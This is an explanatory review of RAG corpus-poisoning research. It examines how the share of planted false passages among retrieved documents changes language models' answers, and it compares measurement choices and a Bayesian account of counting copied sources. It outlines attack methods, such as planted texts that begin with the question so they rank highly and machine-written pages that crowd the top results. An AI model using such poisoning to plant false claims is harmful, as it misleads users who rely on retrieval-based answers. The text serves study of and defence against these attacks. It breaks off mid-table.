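# How the share of false passages among retrieved documents affects a language model's answer

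## What is measured when false passages are mixed with true ones?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents as well as from its training. A search step fetches the few passages from a collection of texts, the corpus, that best match the user's question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. Search engines that print a written answer above their links work this way, and so do many company assistants that answer from internal files. Updating the corpus helps keep answers current without retraining the model. RAG also gives the people who write the documents some control over the answer. Web pages go out of date, reference works contain errors, and some authors publish false claims on purpose, so the passages for a single question may contradict one another.

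Researchers who have measured how the answer changes with the number of false passages have not all counted the same thing, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between their results.

Suppose a user asks what year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the search step returns five passages, which together are called the retrieved context. One gives the correct year, 1889. Another is a planted passage, a text that an experimenter or attacker put among the documents, and it gives the target answer, 1899. The other three cover the tower's height, paint and ticket queues, and don't mention an opening year. If m of the k retrieved passages are planted, the share of false passages is m/k, which here is 1/5, or 20%.

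The 20% figure understates the problem, because only two of the five passages give any year, and one of those two is false. The answer-bearing share, which is the number of planted passages divided by the number of passages that state any answer, is 1/2, or 50%. A reader who knew nothing about the tower would have an even chance of picking the true year, rather than a four-to-one majority pointing to it.

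Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. They gave the top five search results to Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and recorded how much of the evidence for the correct answer appeared alongside the planted passage. The target answer appeared in 10 of 21 outputs (48%) when all of that evidence was present, 31 of 57 (54%) when part of it was, and 19 of 22 (86%) when none was. The nominal share of false passages was 20% throughout. The groups are small and not random (a question for which the search step finds no supporting passage may be harder anyway), but these limitations alone are unlikely to explain a spread from 48% to 86% at the same nominal share.

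### Three ways to change the share

Replacement holds k fixed and swaps true passages for false ones. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) does this with three passages per question, giving false shares of 0, 33, 67 and 100%. Because each added false passage removes a true one, the design cannot show whether a rise in false answers comes from more false text or less true text. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) freezes ten real web pages for each shopping question and, in a chosen number of them, replaces the leading real brand with an invented one, keeping rank, web address, length and style the same. This rules out differences in wording and position, but each edit still leaves one fewer page featuring the real brand. An attacker who plants texts in a live corpus also causes replacement, because the search step returns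 a fixed number of results and each planted text it returns takes another text's place.

False passages can be added to the retrieved documents without removing any true ones. Adding two false passages to five true ones, for example, makes the false share 2/7, or 29%. This also makes the prompt longer and increases the number of documents, and either change can do harm even when nothing in the prompt is false. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) held the total length constant and found that adding documents still made the task harder. Some of the accuracy a model loses when false passages are added would therefore also be lost if the added passages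 were harmless.

Dilution keeps m fixed and adds other passages. It has the same length problem, and its result depends on what the added passages contain. Adding five more passages about paint and tickets to the Eiffel Tower context lowers the share from 20% to 10% but leaves the answer-bearing share at 50%. Adding five passages that give 1889 instead also lowers the share to 10%, but the answer-bearing share drops to 1/7, about 14%. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) separates the two cases by setting planted text against an "untouched" passage, the best ordinary search result, and separately against a "guiding" passage, written to lead the model to the correct answer.

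Some studies control well for length. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tests the model with the one passage that contains the answer, then with five copies of that passage, then with the ordinary set of five results. Comparing one copy with five isolates the effect of length and repetition, and comparing five copies with the ordinary set isolates the effect of the other documents. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote three passages of matched length and news style for every question: a true one, a false one and one that leaves the question open.

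### The corpus and what the model reads

The share of false text in the corpus can differ greatly from m/k, the share among the retrieved passages. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 texts, or about 0.0002% of it. Each planted text opened with the question, so the search step scored it as a near-perfect match. On average, 96% of the five passages that reached the model were planted.

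The ranking method can also work the other way. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added machine-written documents to ten real web pages per question until they made up 67% of the pool. When the additions imitated search-optimised articles, they took about 80% of the top ten results. When the additions were clickbait with altered names and numbers, they took 19% under BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, and about 0.1% when a language model did the ranking. So one corpus share of 67% led to reading shares from almost nothing to four fifths. (These are shares of machine-written text, not of false text. A judge model found that 67% of the search-optimised documents agreed with the reference answer, against 52% of the real web pages and 38% of the altered ones.)

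Some published shares are calculated over an even narrower set of documents. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts in a model's stance at a "poisoning share" of 18.9%, measured among the debate documents on a topic in the corpus. The model reads only five passages, and the planted texts are accurate but one-sided, so we can infer little from this figure about what happens when one passage in five is false.

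### Outcome measures and controls

With documents in the prompt, an answer can go four ways. Lai and Huang label them as correct, adoption of the planted claim, abstention, and other error. In the running example these might be 1889, 1899, "I don't know" and 1887, the year in which construction began and one that a perfectly true passage might mention. Before the documents arrive, the model also has a prior answer, the one it gives from training alone. Four measures follow, for a set of N questions:

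- Accuracy = questions the model answers correctly / N.
- Adoption rate = questions on which the model gives the target answer as its own / N.
- Override rate = questions the model gets right without documents and wrong with them / questions it gets right without documents.
- Flip rate = questions on which the model turns from its prior answer to the opposing one / N.

A model's error rate can overstate how often it adopts the answer in a false passage, because some of its errors are different wrong answers. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers after reading a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct. Counting every error as adoption would give a rate of 96% instead of 60%.

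The override rate is equally broad, because any wrong answer counts towards it, and its denominator varies by model. Lai and Huang found that, of 1,825 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3 answered 749 correctly without documents and GPT-5.1 answered 1,422, so their override rates would cover different sets of questions. On events after the cutoffs, the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% correctly unaided. That leaves very few correct answers to override, so adoption is the only one of the two measures worth reporting. Answer flips suit questions with two sides, such as whether the tower opened before 1890. A flip can also replace a false prior answer with a true one, so a flip rate must specify the direction of the change to measure harm.

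Calculating the override rate or the flip rate requires a run without documents, to establish what the model would have answered on its own. A run with only true passages is just as important. In Yigit-Sert's tests, GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly from training alone. Given three passages with nothing false planted among them, it got 37.8% of those 74 wrong. With three false passages, the override rate was 56.8%. The two runs differ by 19 percentage points, so the override rate alone would overstate the effect of the false passages. The true passages came from an automatic Wikipedia search and were not curated by hand. Some may have been incomplete or irrelevant, which would explain part of the 37.8%.

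The all-true run also shows how often the target answer appears without any false passages. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test, it appeared in 17 of 100 outputs before any were planted. For example, the target for a question about the lead singer of the band Staind was Mike Mushok. He plays guitar in the band, so true passages about Staind can easily name him. Luo and Chen, who used invented brands, found no such case in 275 runs on unaltered pages and 5 in 1,680 runs without any pages.

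### Four reference rules

A measured adoption rate is easier to interpret when compared with the rates that simple rules would produce. The table gives these rates for five passages, assuming that every passage without the false answer states the correct one and that the model would never give the false answer without the passages.

| Planted passages (m of 5) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
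| Share of false passages | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Ignore the passages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that ignores the passages gives the answer it would give without them. The proportional row shows the result if the model picked one passage at random and repeated its answer. A model that follows the majority gives the answer that most of the answer-bearing passages support. In the last row, the model gives a false answer if even one passage is false, however many are true.

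When some passages state no answer, the proportional and majority rules must be applied only to the passages that do. With one planted passage, one true one and three that state no answer, the proportional rule predicts a false-answer rate of 0.5, not 0.2, and the majority rule predicts a tie. A smooth average curve is also weak evidence about how the model settles any particular conflict. Suppose the questions fall into five equal groups, and the model switches to the false answer at one planted passage in the first group, at two in the second, and so on up to five. As the number of planted passages rises from one to five, the average false-answer rate is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, exactly as the proportional rule predicts, although the model doesn't behave proportionally on any single question.

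### Mentioning the target answer and endorsing it

All of these rates depend on how someone decides whether an answer "gives" 1899. The simplest test is string matching, which counts a hit whenever the target answer occurs anywhere in the output. This can produce false hits when the target is short. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the target "no" occurs inside "I do not know". A more serious problem is that string matching also counts careful answers that mention the target answer but reject it, such as "One source gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889".

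Dahal and Xiong scored the same saved outputs in two ways. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question and no protective method in place, 60 of 100 answers contained the target string. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, classified only 35 of those 60 as endorsing it and another 9 as uncertain. Counting every uncertain case as an endorsement would raise the total to 44. The choice of scorer alone can therefore change which rule a model seems to follow. For one planted passage in five, 60% is halfway between the table's values for the proportional rule and "one is enough", while 35% is much closer to the proportional rule.

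The gap widens when a system writes longer answers that discuss the conflict. With TrustRAG, a defense that filters suspicious passages and then asks the model to resolve contradictions, string matching again gave 60 hits, but the judge found 11 endorsements. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 answers that contained the target string only when TrustRAG was on. In 14 of them, the model mentioned the target while doubting or rejecting it.

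Judge models also make errors. In a blind check on 100 outputs, which the two researchers had weighted towards difficult cases, the judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 95 that had a target answer. It agreed with the human label on 64 of the other 69. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) reports better agreement, 98 of 100, for a judge that classifies answers as endorsing, rejecting or unclear. In both disagreements, the judge mistook a hedged mention for an endorsement.

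String matching works in some designs. Luo and Chen asked for a numbered list of recommended products, and 99% of the 1,154 answers that named the fake brand had it in that list, so naming the brand almost always meant recommending it. Zou and colleagues compared string matching with human reading and got similar rates, 97% against 92% for GPT-4 and 97% against 98% for Google's PaLM 2. But their models read almost only planted passages, so they had little contradiction to comment on, which would explain the agreement. Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA figures fit that explanation, since the judge confirmed 35 of 60 matches with one planted passage and 77 of 96 with five. Their figures for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, do not (42 of 64, then 59 of 92), but there the judge left 25 answers undecided in the five-passage condition. If the HotpotQA pattern is general, string matching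 exaggerates adoption most where false passages are few, and a curve drawn from it starts too high.

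## How do answers change as the share of false passages rises?

Models generally give fewer correct answers as the share of false passages rises, but the pattern of decline varies across published experiments. In one, a single false article among dozens halves the number of correct answers a system gives. In another, GPT-4o misses only 14 more of the 74 questions it could answer beforehand when every true passage is replaced with a false one. In a third, two false documents in ten do almost no harm, but eight cause almost total failure. Much of this variation probably arises because most of the experiments did not control how many of the remaining passages stated the true answer.

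### One poisoned article among a hundred passages

Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, poisoned between 1 and 100 Wikipedia articles per question. A program replaced every occurrence of the correct answer in a chosen article with another of the same type, such as a date for a date or a person for a person. They tested FiD and ATLAS, two research systems that read 100 retrieved passages per question. An altered page about the explorer Ed Stafford, for instance, had him walking the length of the "Panthers River" instead of the Amazon, and the system answered "Panthers" even though a page that correctly named the Amazon was also among its top three results.

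The researchers kept only the questions that each system had answered correctly before any poisoning, so every curve starts at 100%. The table gives the percentage of those answers that stayed correct on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of questions from trivia websites.

| Poisoned articles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, Natural Questions | 100 | 50.1 | 33.0 | 25.7 | 17.5 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
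| ATLAS, Natural Questions | 100 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 47.0 | 35.9 | 24.3 | 14.4 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| FiD, TriviaQA | 100 | 87.0 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 61.7 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| ATLAS, TriviaQA | 100 | 91.6 | 81.6 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 32.6 | 29.3 |

The columns count articles, and one article can supply several of the hundred passages. The curves begin to flatten at about 40 articles because by then the attack has reached nearly all the passages. An article therefore supplies two or three passages on average, though one about the subject of the question may supply many more.

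FiD lost 50% of its answers on Natural Questions when one article in 40 was poisoned, while the proportional rule would predict a loss of about 2.5%. This probably doesn't mean that FiD is halfway to the "one is enough" rule, because the program could only poison passages that contained the answer, and for some questions a single article may have held nearly all of them. Poisoning that article would raise the false share of the answer-bearing passages from 0 to nearly 100%, and even a model that always followed the majority would then give the false answer.

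The difference between the two question sets supports this explanation. Weller and colleagues found that TriviaQA questions started with many more passages containing the answer, so more true statements remained after one article was poisoned. With the first poisoned article, FiD lost 13% of its answers on TriviaQA and 50% on Natural Questions. The size of this first loss depended more on the question set than on which of the two systems was used.

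Accuracy also depends on which passages an attacker poisons. It fell more slowly at first when the researchers poisoned retrieved passages at random instead of whole articles. All these losses include wrong answers of any kind, so they give only an upper limit on the adoption rate. Even with 100 articles poisoned, the model still answered some questions correctly, mostly because it had learned the answers in training.

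In the PoisonedRAG attack by Zou and colleagues, planted texts made up nearly all the retrieved passages, so planting more could hardly have raised the false share. The proportional rule and the majority rule both predict a high success rate at that share, so the headline result doesn't show which rule a model follows when only one or two of the five passages are false.

### Ten passages, up to half of them false

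*Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested six chat models with shares of false passages from 10% to 50%. Each model read ten passages, including one to five planted false ones. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Scores fell for every model on all three question sets as the share of false passages rose.

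The score was F1, which averages the proportion of correct answers among the questions the model chose to answer and the proportion among all questions. The prompt offered the true answer, the false answer and "I don't know" as options, so a model could lose points by adopting the false answer or by declining to answer. F1 is therefore a poor measure of how often a model adopts the false answer. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage as the only context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.8 and Llama-3-8B scored 35.1. But Claude gave the false answer to 13% of the questions and abstained on 64%, while Llama gave the false answer to 60% and abstained on 6%. A plot of F1 against the share of false passages would put these two models at almost the same height despite this difference.

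The multiple-choice format also shows the model the true answer even when no passage contains it. A model that has learned a fact only weakly may pick it from a list when it wouldn't have produced it unprompted, so these curves probably understate the harm false passages do to a system that answers in free text.

The paper also suggests that the number of false passages matters more than their share. In a separate test with one planted passage, adding ordinary search results lowered the share but barely improved F1. But ordinary search results often don't state an answer, so adding them may not lower the share of false passages among those that do. One of the paper's own examples asks how many episodes season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23, and the planted passages give 24. The top ten results contained four planted passages and six ordinary ones.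 None of the six gave the number of episodes in season 4, and one gave 24 as the total for season 1. The planted passages therefore made up 40% of the results but all of the passages that stated an answer to the question.

Adding more passages like these six would lower only the first figure. A model would keep giving the false answer whether it followed the majority of the passages that contain an answer or chose among them at random. The flat line therefore doesn't show that the number of false passages matters more than their share.

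Comparing two of the paper's other tests gives better evidence that the number of false passages matters. In one test, the model read a single planted passage, so the share was 100%. In the other, the researchers planted five passages in the corpus and gave the model the top ten search results, so the share could not exceed 50%. These are the F1 scores on Natural Questions with an ordinary prompt and Contriever, one of the paper's five search models.

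| What the model read | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.5 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 80.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| One planted passage | 49.0 | 35.5 | 59.8 | 37.4 | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Ten results, up to five planted | 40.8 | 44.9 | 67.7 | 24.7 | 53.2 | 75.9 |

With the ten results, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude did better, and Llama-3-70B improved by two points. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B did worse, even though at least half of what they read was genuine text. If only the share of false passages mattered, every model should have improved. Repeating a false claim may have made it more persuasive to these two weaker models. The longer prompt may also have confused them, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

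In the paper, "guiding" passages, written to lead the model to the correct answer, had a clearer benefit. Adding them consistently raised F1, and raised it more when there were many planted passages. Unlike ordinary search results, they always change the share of passages that contain an answer.

### Three passages, counted answer by answer

Yigit-Sert's three-passage test covers the full range of shares. Its 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each read the passages in shuffled order and were told to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The published override rates look like smooth curves but rest on few questions, so the counts below are easier to judge.

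| False passages (of 3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, wrong out of 74 known answers | 28 (37.8%) | 31 (41.9%) | 34 (45.9%) | 42 (56.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong out of 48 known answers | 20 (41.7%) | 23 (47.9%) | 28 (58.3%) | 27 (56.3%) |

(The paper says that Llama knew 49 answers, but its percentages fit 48.)

For GPT-4o, the first false passage changed the total by three answers, the second by three more and the third by eight. These are net changes, so some answers may have gone from wrong to right. The sharp break Yigit-Sert describes for Llama at two false passages is a change of five answers.

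GPT-4o lost 28 of the 74 answers even with no false passages. Of the other 46, it lost a net 7% with one false passage, 13% with two and 30% with three. The proportional rule predicts losses of 33%, 67% and 100%, and the majority rule predicts no loss with one false passage and total loss with two or three. GPT-4o came closer to ignoring the false passages than to following either rule. When all three passages were false, it still answered 32 of the 74 questions correctly.

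The paper reports Cochran's Q test, which checks whether the proportion of correct answers is the same in all conditions. The test gave p = 0.004 for GPT-4o and p = 0.0027 for Llama, so the proportion differs between at least some conditions for each model. The test doesn't identify which ones, so it can't establish a threshold at any particular share.

Llama's wrong answers drop from 28 to 27 at the last step. That difference is too small to need an explanation, especially as the models ran with a little randomness in their outputs. The last step might be small anyway because the false passages could contradict each other. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the planted passages for both models, with instructions to subtly contradict the correct answer but not which false answer to give. Three passages about the number of neurons in the brain could therefore have given three different numbers, leaving no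 false answer with a majority even when 100% of the passages were false.

GPT-4o lost 28 answers even with no planted passages, probably partly because the true passages were incomplete or irrelevant. Yigit-Sert kept only the first three or four sentences of each top-ranked paragraph, and TruthfulQA includes questions that an encyclopedia is unlikely to address, such as whether a pen or a sword is more useful in a physical fight. A model instructed to use such passages may say less than it knows. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found a similar loss on Natural Questions, where GPT-4's F1 fell from 94.4 with no documents to 72.5 with the best ordinary search result.

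The paper's confidence scores are consistent with this. Yigit-Sert read each wrong answer and rated its wording 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral or 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.607 points higher on average with three false passages than with none. The scale stops at 2, so the average with no false passages was at most 0.393. That means at least 17 of the 28 wrong answers given with no false passages scored 0. These were hedged replies that a grader looking for the correct fact marked wrong.

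By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o gave at most 11 unhedged wrong answers out of 74 with no false passages, at least 19 with one and at least 34 with three. Unhedged errors therefore at least tripled, while the override count went from 28 to 42. This count rose slowly partly because it already included many hedged replies when there were no false passages, and the false passages seem to have replaced these with unhedged errors. However, only one researcher rated the replies' tone, and a second reader might have separated hedged from neutral replies differently.

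### A jump between two in ten and eight in ten

The curve was much steeper for health questions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 whether particular treatments work. Their true documents were web pages and news articles that human assessors had marked as correct, credible and useful. The false ones included real harmful pages and several types of machine-written text. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each answer took the correct side.

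Texts that a language model had written from scratch to support the wrong side were the most damaging. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 failed to take the correct side on general health questions when the false documents were of this type. Every user question was worded to lean towards the truth.

| False documents | 2 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false documents | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
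| Measured | 0% | 55–61% | 96% | 98% |
| Proportional rule | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Majority rule | 0% | tie | 100% | 100% |

The majority rule fits these results better than the proportional rule. With two false documents in ten, GPT-4.1 made no errors, compared with an error rate of about 7% without any documents. This result also rules out "one is enough" for this material.

Document order may explain some of the model's apparent tendency to follow the majority, because the pools of ten always began with the eight majority documents. Order made little difference in the pairs of documents, but that may not hold for ten long passages. The experiment also used few pools. The published percentages fit 23 general health questions, so the 4% of answers that stayed correct when 80% of the documents were false was a single question. The experiment didn't include pools with three to seven false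 documents, so it can't show how suddenly the answers change as the false share rises.

The kind of false text mattered as much as the share. On questions about COVID-19 treatments, GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly when eight of the ten documents were machine-made rewrites of real harmful pages, but only 25% when the eight were texts written from scratch. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 4 correct answers out of 16 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the texts written from scratch are more fluent and cover the topic more broadly, while the rewrites inherit the weaknesses of the original pages.

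When a ranking model chose the ten passages instead of the researchers, machine-written false passages made up about 92% of the results for COVID-19 and 94% for general health. GPT-4.1 then answered 25% of neutrally worded questions correctly on COVID-19 and 13% on general health. A system that is safe when 20% of passages are false may therefore get little benefit from this in practice, because false texts written to rank well may push the share above 20%.

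GPT-5 was included only in the single-document tests. With the worst texts, it did no better than GPT-4.1, answering 2.6% of neutrally worded general health questions correctly, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1. With real harmful pages written by people, GPT-5 answered 43% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 38%.

### Questions with more than one true answer

The questions so far each had one true answer, but real searches are often ambiguous. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset built to test how models handle such ambiguity. One question is what year Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the professor in 1956, but a planted document gives 1998. The model should report both true years and leave out the false one.

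RAMDocs has 500 such questions, with one to three valid answers each. One to three documents support each valid answer, and the researchers added up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. They made each false document by replacing the correct answer in a retrieved text with a wrong one. The average question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer and 1.70 are false or irrelevant. If about half of the 1.70 are false, then on average around 18% of the documents that give an answer are false.

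The majority rule would do badly here even at such a low share of false passages. Suppose three documents give 1963, one gives 1956 and one gives 1998. The majority supports 1963, which is true but incomplete, and the professor's year, 1956, has the same support as the false year, 1998. To include 1956 and exclude 1998, a model has to use something other than the number of documents.

The best existing method that Wang and colleagues tested, using Llama-3.3-70B, scored 32.6 out of 100 on exact match. A model can lose the point by omitting a valid answer as well as by repeating a false one, so the score does not measure how often models adopt false answers. All the existing methods did worse as support for the valid answers became more uneven across the documents. The researchers' own method, in which copies of the model each read one document and debate the answer, reduced the loss, but a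 substantial gap remained.

### Why the shapes differ

The health experiment comes closest to testing the share itself, because people had confirmed that its true documents supported the right answer. The share of false passages and the answer-bearing share were therefore nearly equal, and the model came close to following the majority. In the other experiments, the two shares could differ widely. Poisoning one Wikipedia article sometimes removed most of the true statements, which would make a curve fall early. Leaving in passages that may never have stated the answer, as Yigit-Sert did, raises the error rate even when no passages are false, so the rate can rise less as false passages are added.

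Question type may also contribute to the difference. A question about whether a treatment works has only two answers, so eight false documents all support the same one. A question about a number has many possible wrong answers, and false passages that contradict each other can't form a majority for any one of them. This would apply to Yigit-Sert's passages but not to those in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which all gave the same target answer.

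We can't say how much of the difference in results comes from the length of the retrieved text, because nobody varied it while keeping the questions, the model and the type of false text the same. Yigit-Sert's models read about ten sentences, GPT-4.1 read ten segments of up to 512 words, and FiD and ATLAS read a hundred passages.

The health data add a little to some evidence that the number of false documents matters separately from their share. One type of machine-written document imitated real harmful pages about the same question. GPT-4.1 answered 55% of the COVID-19 questions correctly after reading one such document alone. With eight of them and two true documents, it answered 37% correctly, although the share of false documents had fallen from 100% to 80%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern on Natural Questions. But 37% is only 6 questions out of 16, and the eight false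 documents came before the true ones.

A model that follows the majority should change its answer when between 50% and 80% of the passages are false, but only Yigit-Sert's condition with two false passages out of three falls in that range. None of the curves includes a model released in 2026. The newest model that was given true and false documents together in any of them is GPT-4.1, from 2025.

Answers to individual questions can change quite differently from the average. Yigit-Sert gives four examples. The model's answer for the number of neurons in the human brain was 86 billion without any passages and 97 billion once two of the three passages were false. Its answer for the surname of a Republican politician called Donald stayed "Rumsfeld" with two false passages and changed to "Trump" with three. It still chose the sword as more useful than the pen with two false passages, though it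 added that a pen could be effective at close quarters, and it chose the pen with three. It never answered that Newton's laws of motion came before Harvard, even when all three passages were false.

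## Do models side with the majority, and do copies count as votes?

On health questions, GPT-4.1 nearly always gave the answer that more of the documents supported. That is sound reasoning if the documents come from writers who checked the facts separately, but a mistake if one person wrote them all. Judging whether a model follows the majority too much or too little requires a standard for how much each passage should count.

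### What a careful reader should conclude

Suppose only two answers are possible, 1889 and 1899, and every passage independently gives the right one with probability r. The reader starts with some odds in favour of 1889. Under Bayes' rule, each passage multiplies those odds by the probability that it would appear if 1889 were right, divided by the probability that it would appear if 1889 were wrong. For a passage that gives 1889, this factor is r/(1 − r). For one that gives 1899, it is (1 − r)/r, so opposing passages cancel out one for one. After n passages for 1889 and m for 1899:

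odds after = odds before × (r/(1 − r))^(n − m)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + (n − m) × log(r/(1 − r))

With r = 0.7, each unopposed passage multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The table shows the results for a reader who starts with even odds.

| Passages for 1889 (n) | Passages for 1899 (m) | Share of false passages | Odds for 1889 | Probability of 1889 |
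|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | 40% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 12.7 | 93% |
| 20 | 10 | 33% | about 4,800 | 99.98% |

The difference n − m between the number of passages on each side determines how sure the reader should be. Two passages against one and 20 against 10 have the same share of false passages, but the first justifies a weak preference and the second near certainty. Three against two justifies no more confidence than a single unopposed passage.

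A reader who must name one year should always name the likelier one, which here is the year given in most of the passages. With two passages against one, this reader is right 70% of the time. A reader who followed the proportional rule would give the majority answer only two times in three and be right 57% of the time.

The answer that most passages support can still be the less likely one. If the reader begins with odds of 10 to 1 on 1889, two passages for 1899 only reduce them to 1.8 to 1. Passages also differ in reliability, so each should count according to its own r. One passage with r = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, which is more than the combined factor of 5.4 (2.33 × 2.33) from two opposing passages with r = 0.7.

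Agreement between passages is stronger evidence when many wrong answers are possible, because honest authors seldom make the same mistake by chance. If an author gives the right year with probability 0.7, and is otherwise equally likely to give any of four wrong years, a passage for 1889 favours that year over any particular rival by 0.7/0.075, or 9.3 to 1. When one person plants several passages that all give 1899, their agreement looks like evidence for the same reason, even though it was arranged.

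### What a copy is worth

The formula assumes that the passages err independently. A copy is right or wrong whenever its original is, so it adds no evidence. Suppose three copies of one page give 1899 and two independent pages correctly give 1889. Counting the copies once leaves two sources against one, so 1889 has a probability of 70% and should be the answer. Counting every page would give 1899 a three-to-two majority and lower the probability of 1889 to 30%.

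A reader often can't tell whether agreeing reports are independent or copied. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves this for two reports. If each is 70% reliable and one is a copy of the other, the answer they share has a 70% probability of being correct. If they are independent, the probability is 84%. The text is identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the text must give the same probability for both, and it will be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

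Many real passages fall between these extremes. For example, two newspapers may rewrite the same agency report and each add its own mistakes. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. They are worth three if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are exact copies. Even moderate dependence removes most of the value of the second and third reports, but always counting a source once slightly undercounts the evidence unless the reports are exact copies.

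By this standard, the planted texts in most attack experiments deserve very little weight. The five texts that PoisonedRAG plants for each question are worded differently, but all support the answer one attacker chose. A reader who knew this would count them as one source at most, and would probably ignore it. A model that sees only the texts has to either infer that they share an origin or treat them as independent sources.

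### The runs behind "majority rule"

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, reported that language models follow a "majority rule". Their direct evidence is one run with LLaMA2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on questions from Natural Questions. They gave it 5, 10 or 20 passages and set the ratio of truthful to misleading ones at 2:0, 2:1, 2:2, 1:2 or 0:2. They scored each output by recall, the proportion of the correct answer's words that it contained. The model tended to favour the answer that more passages supported.

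If these ratios are counts and the remaining passages were irrelevant, two misleading passages and one truthful one among 20 mean that 10% of all passages are false, but 67% of those that give an answer are. The model's lean towards the more frequent answer fits the 67% figure. However, the run can't distinguish following the majority from the proportional rule, since both predict more false answers as the ratio of misleading to truthful passages rises. It also includes only one model and, if the ratios are counts, never more than two passages supporting either answer.

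Jin and colleagues also tested eight models on sets of ten passages with equal numbers of truthful and misleading ones, a tie under the majority rule. LLaMA2 7B's recall of the correct answer fell from 61.9% without misleading passages to 42.6% with them, while its outputs contained 49.6% of the words in the false answers. For five of the eight models, the outputs overlapped more with the false answer than with the true one. ChatGPT favoured the true answer, at 61.1% against 46.7%. These figures total more than 100%, so some of its replies must have mentioned both answers, or the answers must have shared words.

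The truthful and misleading passages were equal only in number. The truthful ones came from Wikipedia, while ChatGPT wrote the misleading ones to support a particular false answer. If a model favoured the false answer, it could be because of how directly the misleading passages addressed the question.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give fuller numbers for what they call following the herd. They first asked each model a question without documents and had it write a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. Finally, they put various mixtures of supporting and opposing passages in the prompt and had the model choose its original answer, the opposing answer or "uncertain".

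The table shows how often four of the eight models chose the opposing answer on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. The percentages are calculated from the published ratios and leave out "uncertain" replies.

| Passages against the prior answer | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 13.8% | 57.0% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 96.3% |
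| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 24.6% | 49.7% | 91.1% |
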